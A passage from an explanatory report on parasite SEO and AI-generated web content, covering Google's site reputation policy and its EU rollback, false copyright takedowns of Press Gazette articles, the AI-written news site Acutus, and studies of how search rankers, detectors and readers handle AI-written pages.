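The rule fits Clickout's partnerships with other people's sites better than its purchases of sites. Google defines third-party content as content from "a separate entity than the host site", and a company that owns a site outright can argue that its casino pages are its own. Google's rule against exploiting expired domains doesn't quite cover the purchases either, because these sites were still operating when they changed hands. The rule against scaled content abuse isn't limited to third-party content or expired domains. A Google spokesperson cited that rule to Waugh but didn't comment on any particular site. Press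 Gazette nevertheless attributes Google's 2024 penalty against Techopedia, a technology site under Clickout's control, to reputation abuse.

Techopedia recovered from that penalty, but Google penalized it again a year later. Clickout then abandoned it and laid off many of its staff. Vince Nero of the marketing company BuzzStream says most such sites are "in it for quick wins" and do not last long.

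### The dispute with European publishers

Newspapers complained that the rule also penalized them for an ordinary way of earning money. Many run sponsored sections, product reviews with affiliate links, or pages of discount codes supplied by a specialist company. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual action could remove such a section from search almost overnight. In *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the trade group News Media Europe argued that the rule deprived thousands of publishers of revenue and existed to protect Google's ranking systems.

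The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies treat businesses that depend on them. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission was examining whether Google treated publishers on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google called the investigation misguided and pointed out that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim.

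A newspaper whose own editors have overseen its discount codes for years is not deceiving anyone. But readers of a casino review on a newspaper's site may reasonably assume that the newspaper vouches for it, and a rule that exempted anything a publisher called a partnership would be easy to evade.

Google gave way in August 2026, when its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that from 30 August, manual actions under the rule would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). The penalties continue elsewhere, but for searchers in the EEA, Google may instead treat the offending section as a separate site, which over time has to rank on its own merits.

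Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares the European approach to withdrawing a subsidy, and thinks a casino section may end up ranking as low as it would under a penalty. The drop will probably take longer, because Google says that a separated section does not immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. That delay matters little to a newspaper with a modest coupon page, but it helps anyone looking for quick gains. Separation also makes little sense for a site that has become entirely a casino guide, because it has no honest main section left.

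The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed "the repeal of this policy". He said the Commission would monitor the new version, but did not announce an end to the investigation. "Repeal" is too strong even for Europe, where Google still reviews sites and can separate a section from its host.

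Publishers outside Europe benefited too. Google's reviewers everywhere now once again consider how much editorial control the host has over the pages, which Google dismissed as irrelevant in 2024. They also consider the pages' design, quality and stated authorship, and whether the same text appears on other sites.

Britain is outside the European Economic Area, so the change does not protect Clickout's pages from manual actions in British results. It could help the German-language casino articles published under Touati's name, although Google can still act against them under its other spam rules.

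### Press Gazette's missing articles

Press Gazette published its first investigation on 25 March 2026. Within days it had disappeared from Google, even in searches for its exact headline. Someone had used the same method as Eliminalia, sending Google a copyright notice that accused Press Gazette of "copying our entire content word for word, including all images". The supposed original was a 2024 article on a similar topic in The Verge, an American technology site, but The Verge had not made the complaint. The sender appeared in the Lumen database only as the "US Hub" of an unnamed private entity, according to Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*.

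A similar notice removed trade site Search Engine Land's article about the investigation. Press Gazette reported the removals on 30 March and asked Google for an explanation. Both articles were back the next day.

Google removed a second Press Gazette article from its search results, the 19 June story about She Kicks and the other football sites. This time the sender of the copyright claim called itself DRF Corp. The supposed original was a deleted Reddit post, about a month old, which promised the "Brutally Honest Truth" about casinos outside Gamstop and had nothing to do with football reporters. Ponsford (2026) reported the removal on 30 June in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, and the article was back in the search results by 2 July.

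| Article | Published | Removal reported | Back in results | Longest possible absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investigation | 25 March | 30 March | 31 March | 6 days |
| Football sites | 19 June | 30 June | 2 July | 13 days |

Nobody has published the exact dates the articles disappeared, but Waugh says both returned after a few days. Google did not notify Press Gazette either time, and the publication learned of the removals from SEO professionals following the story.

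The articles came back sooner than the formal appeal process allows. Even if Press Gazette had filed a counter-notice on the day it published the football article, the minimum wait of ten business days would have lasted until 3 July. Google apparently reversed its decisions after Press Gazette and prominent SEO consultants complained in public. A small site without such a following might have waited weeks.

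**The claimant's identity is not established in either case.** Clickout had an obvious motive, but so did the casinos its sites promoted and other companies in the same business. The two notices share much of their wording, so one person may have sent both, or two people may have used the same template. Tax Policy Associates found 180 identical notices, which shows that a shared template is possible. Waugh found that DRF Corporation, or someone using its name, had filed more than 10,000 requests, so the sender may well have been a hired service with many customers. Press Gazette has published no response from Clickout about the notices.

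The account of what happened to Clickout's sites has a similar gap. Ponsford credits Press Gazette's reporting with getting some of them removed from Google, but the March investigation came too late to have caused the removal of at least one, Esports Insider. A manager had already cited that removal when dismissing Touati, whose employment ended two days before the investigation appeared. Earlier articles about Clickout's invented reporters may have alerted Google, or Google may have acted without prompting.

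### An interview request from "Michael Chen"

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen. Chen wanted a comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already contained the story's full headline and offered only a written interview. It came from a general address at a publication called The Wire by Acutus, and a web search found no reporter by that name there.

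Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. Johnston reports in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Acutus had started on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles without naming any author or editor. The AI detector Pangram classified 69% of the articles as wholly AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as entirely human-written.

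A detector can be wrong, but the site's code also suggested that AI was writing the articles. It contained a form for creating stories, with a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that "the AI interviewer" should ask. A public database behind the homepage recorded each article's automated review. Someone typically took 44 seconds to resolve all the problems the software had flagged, then published the article 10 seconds later. The site published 42 articles that the software still rated as needing revision.

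Many quotations came from older web pages, but at least one person had given Acutus an interview. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. Johnston infers that Fuller, like Calvin, had been approached by software.

The link to a public relations firm is more circumstantial. Johnston found only four Twitter posts that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs in New Hampshire, had written or shared two of them. One Acutus article quoted Hynes as an expert. Other articles supported causes of Novus's listed clients, including PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group. An article attacking the middlemen who negotiate drug prices listed "PhRMA statements" among its internal sources, though it quoted nobody from PhRMA. Together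 these details make it likely that Novus had some part in the site, but Johnston did not find a contract, a payment or a registration in the firm's name.

He goes further and suggests that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president may have paid for the site. The fund, Leading the Future, opposes much AI regulation. One of its founders runs the consulting firm Targeted Victory, which is on Novus's client list, and Acutus repeated many of the fund's arguments. These connections show that the people involved probably knew one another, but they don't establish that the fund paid for the site. The Midas Project is a longstanding critic of OpenAI, and Johnston says the same political operation had attacked him online.

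OpenAI did not answer Futurism's questions before the article came out. OpenAI and Leading the Future later distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. Johnston's article includes no reply from Novus or Hynes. Acutus stopped publishing after it was exposed.

Hardly anyone had read Acutus, but it could still have harmed particular people. One article attacked John Sherman, a campaigner on AI risks, over remarks about data centers on his podcast. It named the clients of his video production company and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Those inquiries could cost Sherman business even if the article never appeared in a search for his name.

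### The missing before-and-after rankings

None of the investigations described so far documents AI-generated pages pushing specific critical coverage down a client's search results. Draper had rankings for two of Terakeet's clients, but described staff writers. The Post had rankings for Hernán Gabriel Westmann, but his name appeared in Eliminalia's articles before ChatGPT existed. The evidence of AI writing is strong for Clickout and Acutus, but Clickout's pages compete for gambling searches and Acutus barely appeared in Google.

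The Soft2bet affair comes close, because someone bought favorable articles on a news site while critical ones disappeared. But Peigné attributes the disappearance to false copyright notices, and does not report that AI wrote the favorable articles.

Reputation firms recommend the practice. In Search Engine Land's *The AI-driven reputation repair toolkit*, Anthony Will, the chief executive of Reputation Resolutions, advises companies to use language models to identify the search terms associated with their bad press and write pages that compete for those terms. He lists this under "What's working", but names no client and gives no rankings. He concedes that search engines' growing preference for forum posts and other user-generated content has made suppression harder. Search Engine Land's *AI and online reputation* gives only a hypothetical example, of a business with an outdated news story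 on its first page of search results.

These articles are decent evidence that firms use AI for suppression, since it would be odd for a firm to recommend a cheaper way to do its main job and not use it. They are poor evidence that it works, because the people who wrote them sell the service or write for people who do. The lack of a documented case is not strong evidence of failure either, because successful campaigns are secret, and a dozen well-edited generated profiles would look much like the ones Terakeet's staff wrote by hand. Leaked documents and employees who talked exposed Terakeet, and a firm that replaces its writers with a language model has fewer employees who might talk.

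## How much generated text gets through search systems

Generated pages can bury a client's bad press only if search engines rank them highly. Without rankings from such a campaign, the nearest evidence is research on search systems in general. Some researchers build a small collection of pages, knowing which ones a model wrote, and see which ones a ranking program picks. Others send real queries to live search engines and use a detector to estimate how many of the results are generated. Both methods count AI-written pages, which may still be true and useful.

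### The retrieval collapse experiment

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the South Korean search company Naver predict that search will decline in two stages. First, well-made generated pages take over the top results. The answers stay as good as before, so nobody notices that they now draw on fewer independent sources. Then poor or deliberately misleading pages enter the results too.

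The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries used to train and test ranking software. For each question, they collected ten pages from Google's results. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model of the kind a content farm might choose, then wrote two sets of twenty pages per question. For the polished set, they told it to act as an SEO specialist, and it combined several of the ten original pages into one article that included their more distinctive keywords. For the adversarial set, it wrote a catchy draft without using the originals, then replaced correct names and figures with plausible wrong ones.

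Yu and colleagues added generated pages to the ten originals one at a time, until they made up two-thirds of the pool. At each step, a ranker chose the top ten pages, and a language model used them to answer the question. The researchers never put polished and adversarial pages in the same pool, so they tested each stage separately and could not show that the first leads to the second.

### Two kinds of ranker

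One of the rankers was BM25, a formula from the 1990s that many search systems still use as a first filter. It scores a page by the words it shares with the query. Each query word adds

rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

where f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length and A is the average length. The settings k and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. On a page of average length, one mention of a word earns 1.0 times its rarity score, two earn about 1.4 and ten earn just under 2. Stuffing a page with one keyword therefore gains little, while using several rare words from the query gains a lot. The prompt for the polished pages asked for just such words.

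The other ranker was GPT-5-nano itself, which ordered the pages by how well their meaning matched the question. This takes far more computing time per query than BM25.

| Generated share of the pool | Polished pages in BM25's top ten | Polished pages in the language model's top ten | Adversarial pages in BM25's top ten | Adversarial pages in the language model's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
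| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

### Twenty polished pages and ten originals

The last mixture had twenty polished pages and ten originals for each question. If BM25 had picked its top ten at random, an average of 6.7 would have been polished pages. It actually picked an average of 8.1 polished pages and 1.9 originals. A polished page therefore had a 40% chance of reaching the top ten (8.1 out of 20), and an original had a 19% chance (1.9 out of 10).

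So BM25 favored each polished page by about two to one. The ratio was the same in the half-and-half mixture, where polished pages took 6.8 places and originals 3.2, so the rise from 68% to 81% came from the number of generated pages. Someone who can publish without limit can fill most of the places with only a modest advantage per page, or none.

The originals held all of the top ten places at first and about two at the end. Reputation firms sell this kind of displacement, but it would be harder to achieve on Google. The rankers here judged only the text, while the originals had presumably earned their places on Google partly through links and the standing of their sites. The polished pages also drew on whatever the originals contained, whereas a firm would have to leave out the unwelcome facts and still match the query equally well.

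### Accuracy and diversity

Polished pages hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. With the language model as ranker, accuracy rose from 68% with no generated pages to 70% in the last mixture, and with BM25 it stayed at about 68%. This is not very surprising, because the polished pages were more often correct than the pages they displaced. A larger model compared each page with the known answer and judged 67% of the polished pages correct, against 52% of the originals.

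Yu and colleagues measured only the share of generated pages, though they describe the loss of human-written sources as a collapse in diversity. Their concern is still reasonable, because each polished page blended the same ten originals. A reader who found eight of these pages in agreement would have learned much less than from eight people who had each looked into the question. If one original contained a mistake, several of the pages could repeat it.

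### The 19% figure

The adversarial pages did much worse, holding about 19% of the top-ten places under BM25 in the last mixture. Yu and colleagues write that BM25 exposed about 19% of harmful content, but only about two of the twenty adversarial pages, or roughly one in ten, reached the top ten. An original page had an 81% chance of doing so in that mixture, making it more than eight times as likely to appear there as an adversarial page.

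The label "harmful" is also imprecise, since the judge still marked 38% of the adversarial pages correct. The language model kept nearly all of them out of its top ten, but this doesn't prove that it detected false statements. Unlike the polished pages, the adversarial pages contained altered facts, and the model had also written them without the top-ranked pages to draw on. They may have ranked poorly because they fitted the questions less well. A fairer test of resistance to false statements would change one fact in each polished page.

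With BM25, answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% as adversarial pages accumulated. This drop may be mostly noise, although Yu and colleagues treat it as damage. When the language model did the ranking, accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though almost no adversarial pages reached the top ten. Adversarial pages also made up at most 0.5% of the citations from the model that wrote the answers.

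### Whether rankers prefer AI writing

The idea that search software might rank AI-written text above human-written text dates from 2023. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prompted Llama 2 and ChatGPT to rewrite scientific abstracts without changing their meaning, and Llama 2 to do the same with Wikipedia passages. They then ran searches over the originals and rewrites together. Human judges found the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of the pairs they compared, and equally well written in most.

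The preference appeared in neural retrievers, which turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. One of them, ANCE, put a relevant Llama 2 rewrite first for about 25% of the questions on scientific abstracts, and a relevant original first for about 15%. The gap was larger in programs that re-sort an initial list of results, reaching 40% to 20%. BM25 put originals first more often than Llama 2's rewrites, for 27% of the questions compared with 21%, but was evenly split when ChatGPT had done the rewriting.

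Dai and colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. AI writing is more predictable than human writing, and neural retrievers are built on language models. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this explanation, arguing that the retrievers overrate predictable text.

Later tests confirmed the preference but traced it to training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the 2023 result, then tested retrievers before they had been trained on queries matched with relevant passages. Before that training, one retriever, Contriever, ranked the human version of a scientific abstract first more often than the AI version (28% to 23%). After training on MS MARCO, it ranked the AI version first more often (31% to 24%). Xion and Nejdl also found that a retriever's own measure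 of predictability was barely better than chance at identifying relevant text.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on labeled examples favored AI text on almost every collection, while the other eight showed mixed preferences. In the training set MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are smoother and slightly more specific than the rest, as is AI text. A retriever trained on these labels can therefore learn to reward the style along with the content. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by balancing the training examples, and a search company could probably do the same.

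The flaw found in 2023 is therefore real but correctable, and it affects one type of software. The finding does not show that Google has the flaw, since Google combines many signals and doesn't publish its models. How a page is produced may also matter more than whether a model wrote it. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching formulas don't consistently favour human or AI text. One such formula, BM25, ranked human text slightly higher when the AI versions were plain rewrites, but ranked AI text much higher when Yu's model had filled it with the right keywords.

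### What detector errors do to the count

On a live search engine nobody knows for certain which pages are generated, so researchers rely on detectors. A detector makes two kinds of mistake: it flags some human pages and misses some generated ones. If p is the true share of generated pages, s the proportion of them that the detector catches, and e the proportion of human pages it wrongly flags, then

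flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × e

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pages are generated, and that a detector catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of human pages. It flags the 500 plus 95 of the 9,500 human pages, so 16% of the flagged pages are human. He and Govindan (2026) use these rates in *DeGenTWeb* to explain why a 1% error rate is too high when most pages are human. If the detector also misses 31% of the generated pages, it flags 345 of them plus the same 95 human pages. The total of 440 is below the true 500, even though more than a fifth of the flagged pages are human. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, a survey can come close to the right total with a detector that is unreliable for individual pages.

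By judging whole sites from fifteen pages each, He and Govindan reduced the share of human-written sites wrongly flagged as AI-generated to 0.12%. The wrongly flagged sites included one that hosted the Bible, because detectors tend to mistake text memorized in training for AI writing.

Missed AI pages are now the bigger problem. The website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, and He and Govindan's method flagged none of the 67 sites they made with the new version. It also missed sites written with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram, the detector NewsGuard uses, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test, but using it for the whole survey would have cost more than 300 times as much. Surveys that use free detectors will therefore increasingly undercount AI pages, and an apparent slowdown in AI writing may only mean that the models have improved.

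Two groups can get very different results even with the same detector. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* describes running English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, through an open version of Pangram. According to Pew's *Weekly Roundup*, one in ten of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial editing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled the same archive, relied largely on the same detector, and estimated 24% for August. It corrected for false positives and false negatives and left out pages with very little text, while Pew counted the pages the detector flagged. These choices probably explain most of the difference.

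### Google and Bing results

People complained about low-quality pages in search results before generated pages became common. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,392 product searches, such as "best headphones", for about a year, until September 2023, on Bing, DuckDuckGo and a service that passes on Google's results. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more repetitive. Google's updates helped until spammers adapted. Fortune (2024) noted that Google still did better than its two competitors.

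Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that a language model had written some of the pages but did not measure this. Google introduced its rule against scaled content abuse soon afterwards, and researchers began to count AI-written results directly. Their figures cannot show whether affiliate spam has declined, because a page can be AI-written without being affiliate spam, or the reverse.

The best recent figures for Google come from Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. For *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, Law (2026) collected the top ten results for 100,000 searches in June 2026. About 150,000 of the pages were in the company's database and had at least 350 words, enough for its AI detector. The detector rated at least 80% of the text as AI-written on 8.4% of the pages in first place and 11.7% of those in tenth. The average across all ten positions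 was about 10%, or one such page in every ten results.

Law gives no error rates for the detector, which the company built. The detector rated 17% of the text on the median first-place page as AI-written, which could mean that light AI editing is now normal or that the detector often flags human sentences. The 80% threshold should filter out much of this noise. The trend from first to tenth place is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves, since the same errors affect every position.

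The gentle slope suggests that Google doesn't simply block AI writing. In a separate sample, Law found that Google had indexed 40% of the most heavily AI-written pages, compared with 49% of those with the least AI text. Pages with little or moderate AI text also appeared in search results two to three times as often as the others. Law thinks Google is responding to poor quality, which often goes with AI writing, but acknowledges that heavily AI-written sites may also be newer and have fewer links.

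The survey by Visokay and colleagues supports the link-based explanation. They sorted websites by PageRank and estimated that 11.6% of pages on the best-linked sites contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% on the least-linked. A search engine that favors well-linked sites would therefore show a smaller share of generated pages than the web as a whole, even if it could not recognize them. This would protect searches for common topics better than searches for a private person's name.

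The gap between the web and search results looks larger in figures from Graphite, a marketing firm. Graphite judged 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 to be mainly AI-written. eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* describes an earlier Graphite count, which found that only 14% of top-ranking Google pages were mainly AI-written. Part of the gap may be due to age, because the first figure covers only new articles, while search results include many pages from before ChatGPT.

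Bing seems to filter less. He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to questions between February and August 2025. For 44% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly AI-written site, and such sites made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify. The median rank within the top twenty was 12 for these sites and 11 for the rest. Both shares are probably too low, because the detector misses text from many newer models.

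### Pages cited in AI answers

Chatbots that search the web choose a few pages and write an answer from them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English-language questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram classified 3,056 of those, or 16%, as AI-written.

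The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure appears to be a share of all the pages it cited, including those without readable text, so it would be closer to 10% on the same basis as the overall 16%. That is still far below Copilot's share, which may be higher partly because Copilot searches with Bing.

Before the audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 human texts and 200 generated ones, and it classified all of them correctly. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23% (16% divided by 0.69). Pangram could also have flagged some human pages, since a perfect score on 200 human texts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. With that rate and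 no missed pages, the true share would be about 15%. The true figure is probably between the two, although the 105 articles all came from news and lifestyle sites and may not represent the rest of the web.

Most of the flagged pages came from sites that the chatbots rarely cited, and two-thirds of the sites with any flagged pages had only one. But some were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a flagged page could be a sound study whose authors had used a chatbot to improve their English. Another 28 came from Factually, a site presented as an "AI-powered research tool", with a warning that it isn't perfect. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, but they looked through 200 of them for a statement that the author had used AI and found none.

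## The Cornell experiments: trust in results pages that contain falsehoods

*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments at Cornell University on how people judge a results page that mixes accurate and false information. In them, 3,196 Americans responded to searches about Covid-19. The experiments are only indirect evidence about whether people believe generated pages, because they took place in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and none of the results was AI-written.

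### Ten results, one of them false

Each participant saw an imitation results page for a question about Covid-19, with ten results in random order. In the control groups, all ten were accurate. For everyone else, one of the top three was false. Participants had to scroll to the bottom of the page and then click the one result they would choose to answer the question. The click did not open a web page. The results page appeared again with one result highlighted, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it was trustworthy. They therefore judged only a headline, a source and a few lines of text.

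The results pages in the first experiment were about whether Covid vaccines were safe for children. The accurate results came from established medical websites and the false ones from social media. The false result was first, second or third on a Google page, or third on a DuckDuckGo page.

The second experiment used the same texts but replaced their sources with 13 websites that hardly anyone had recognized in a trial run. Participants could no longer accept a claim because it came from a health agency, or dismiss one because it came from social media. The researchers also reworded the rating question to ask specifically about the source.

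The third experiment kept the unfamiliar sources but used questions on which medical sources disagreed, such as whether wearing two masks is worthwhile. No real result was clearly false, so the researchers wrote false ones, with claims such as "Covid is a hoax", and always put them in third place. Some participants also saw a warning banner at the top of the page.

| | Experiment 1 (January 2022) | Experiment 2 (April 2022) | Experiment 3 (August 2022) |
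|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 998 | 998 | 1,200 |
| Sources | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| Fall in the odds of a click per step down | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| Average trust in accurate results (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 2.81 | 2.55 |
| How much less participants trusted false results | 1.70 points | 0.91 points | 0.73 points |

Williams-Ceci and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. They departed from the plan in small ways, such as dropping one test because too few people clicked on a false result.

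### Rank changed clicks but not trust

Across the three experiments, each step down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by 16%. The nine steps from first place to tenth therefore leave about a fifth of the original odds (0.84⁹ ≈ 0.21). In the first experiment, an accurate result in first place had a 22% chance of a click, so the same result in tenth place would have had a 5% to 6% chance. Clicks probably fall faster in ordinary searches, where people don't have to scroll past all ten results before choosing.

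Participants trusted accurate results about the same amount at every rank, whether or not they had clicked on them. This null result does not prove that rank has no effect, but the first experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a small one.

Only 2.6% of the roughly 2,200 people who saw a false result at the top of the page clicked on it, compared with the 10% expected from random clicking. Participants rated false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones on average. A false result did not reduce clicks on the accurate result below it or trust in the accurate results around it. Cornell's press release, *Most people trust accurate search results when the stakes are high* (Blackwood, 2024), quotes Williams-Ceci calling this "hopeful evidence" that people do not lose faith in everything else on the page.

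### Why a click is a poor measure of trust

Participants trusted the results they clicked 0.69 points more than the others. They clicked higher results more often but did not trust them more. This may be because people read from the top and click on the first result that looks good enough. If all ten are about equally good, most people will stop early and the top results will get most of the clicks, but anyone asked to rate the tenth result will find it as good as the first.

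Williams-Ceci and colleagues also checked whether people click on high-ranked results because they think them more relevant, but relevance ratings did not vary with rank either. That leaves convenience as the most likely reason. Psychologists call people who avoid mental effort where possible cognitive misers. Participants trusted the results they clicked on more, perhaps because people click on what they trust, or because they justify a choice they have just made. The experiments cannot tell which, because participants always clicked before they rated.

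Earlier researchers had mostly measured clicks. In a 2007 experiment titled "In Google We Trust", Pan and coauthors found that people tended to click on high-ranked results even when independent judges considered them the least relevant on the page, but they did not ask whether people trusted those results. Haas and Unkel asked for credibility ratings in 2017, but they showed each result by itself, so its rank could not influence the rating.

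The Cornell results suggest that pushing a newspaper report down the results page reduces how many people click on it, but not how much its readers trust it. Someone who scrolls far enough to find the report about the roofer Owen Tarrow's fine should believe it as readily as if it had come first, although the experiments did not include a second results page.

Position can still affect what people think about a subject, because they may read only the top of the page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation results pages about disputed health topics, most of them with an AI answer that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with pages that had no AI answer, these pages moved attitudes towards the side the answer stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An answer at the top moved attitudes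 slightly more than one in the middle, but position made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. An AI answer is more prominent than an ordinary link, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the first link.

### The banner that lowered trust in accurate results

The third experiment compared two banners with no banner. One was a notice that Google introduced for breaking news, which begins "It looks like these results are changing quickly" and adds that reliable sources can take time to publish. This notice did not affect trust. The researchers wrote the other banner, keeping the second sentence but warning that the reputations of the sources were unknown. Their banner lowered the average rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47.

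A quarter of a point is a small effect on a five-point scale. The partial eta squared was 0.006, so the choice of banner explained about 0.6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Ratings of false results seemed to fall by a similar amount, but too few people had rated them to be sure, and those ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. The data therefore do not establish Blackwood's statement that banners reduced trust in accurate information even more than in misinformation.

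In the press release, Macy called the backfire effect "very alarming", which is a strong description of a small effect from a banner that Google did not use. The participants' reaction was also reasonable. They did not know the websites, and the banner correctly warned that some sources may be unreliable without identifying them, so participants had grounds to trust all of them a little less. The banner did not drive anyone towards the false results. An experiment on DuckDuckGo has tested warnings on real searchers.

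In practice, few people would have seen such banners. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) sent Google 1.4 million queries from social media posts in each of three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. About 1% of the queries brought up a banner, and nearly all of those banners warned only that Google had found no close match. The "changing quickly" notice appeared for two to ten queries per round.

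Google also had a banner for low-quality results, which was closer to the Cornell researchers' version. It appeared for about 0.02% of queries in the first round and had disappeared by the third, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to find similar pages, and it flagged 29 to 58 times as many as Google did.

### How the falsehoods were chosen

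Williams-Ceci and colleagues deliberately chose false results that were easy to reject. Before the first experiment, they asked 30 people to pick out the false items from lists of results, and kept those picked most often. Another 80 people rated the accuracy of candidates for the third experiment, and the researchers chose ones that scored clearly lower than the real results. This was a sound way to make sure participants noticed the falsehood, but it makes the 2.6% figure weak evidence about subtler ones.

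The participants were also unusually well prepared to judge claims that vaccines were dangerous. In the first experiment, 85% supported vaccination and 7% did not, while 66% leaned liberal and 26% conservative. Most had presumably made up their minds about such claims long before they saw the page. Experiments at New York University, by contrast, found that searching online to check a false news story can make people more likely to believe it.

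Familiar source names seem to have helped participants a great deal in telling accurate results from false ones. When unfamiliar websites replaced the familiar ones, the gap in trust between accurate and false results shrank from 1.70 points to 0.91, even though the texts were the same. Most of the change came from the accurate results, whose average rating fell by 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants and slightly different questions. If it holds, searchers initially trust a generated news site with a respectable name about as much as an honest local newspaper they have never heard of, and can tell the two apart only by their text.

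### Whether readers recognize AI writing

Searchers could discount AI-generated pages if they recognized them, but most people do little better than guessing. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Of the 24 results for text, only two were clearly better than chance. One came from an experiment with 21 women who chatted with a partner that might be a chatbot. Those who knew of this possibility in advance were right 85% of the time, and those who did not were right 52% of the time. A searcher who has no reason to suspect a page is in the same position as the women who did not know.

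The count of two in 24 somewhat understates readers' ability. Ramos treated the number of judges as the sample size, so a very small panel could not convincingly beat chance however well it did. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy program identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements, but their result did not count as beating chance.

Tests with more recent models give results similar to the review's. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. The second figure looks worse than guessing because it counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. When readers did decide, they judged altered posts to be AI 276 times and human 275 times. They called human posts human three times as often as they called them AI, so they seem to assume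 that a person wrote a text unless something suggests otherwise.

Expert knowledge of a subject does not help much in recognizing AI-written text about it. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 research abstracts in their own field, some written by people and some by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. They recognized 49.3% of the AI abstracts, and only 40% of Claude's.

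Experience with AI writing helps far more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge articles, half of them AI-written. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five frequent users caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But one frequent user, who relied heavily on signs of informal writing, caught 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's newer o1-pro model, and none when the model had instructions to sound human. Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, and all the models date from 2024.

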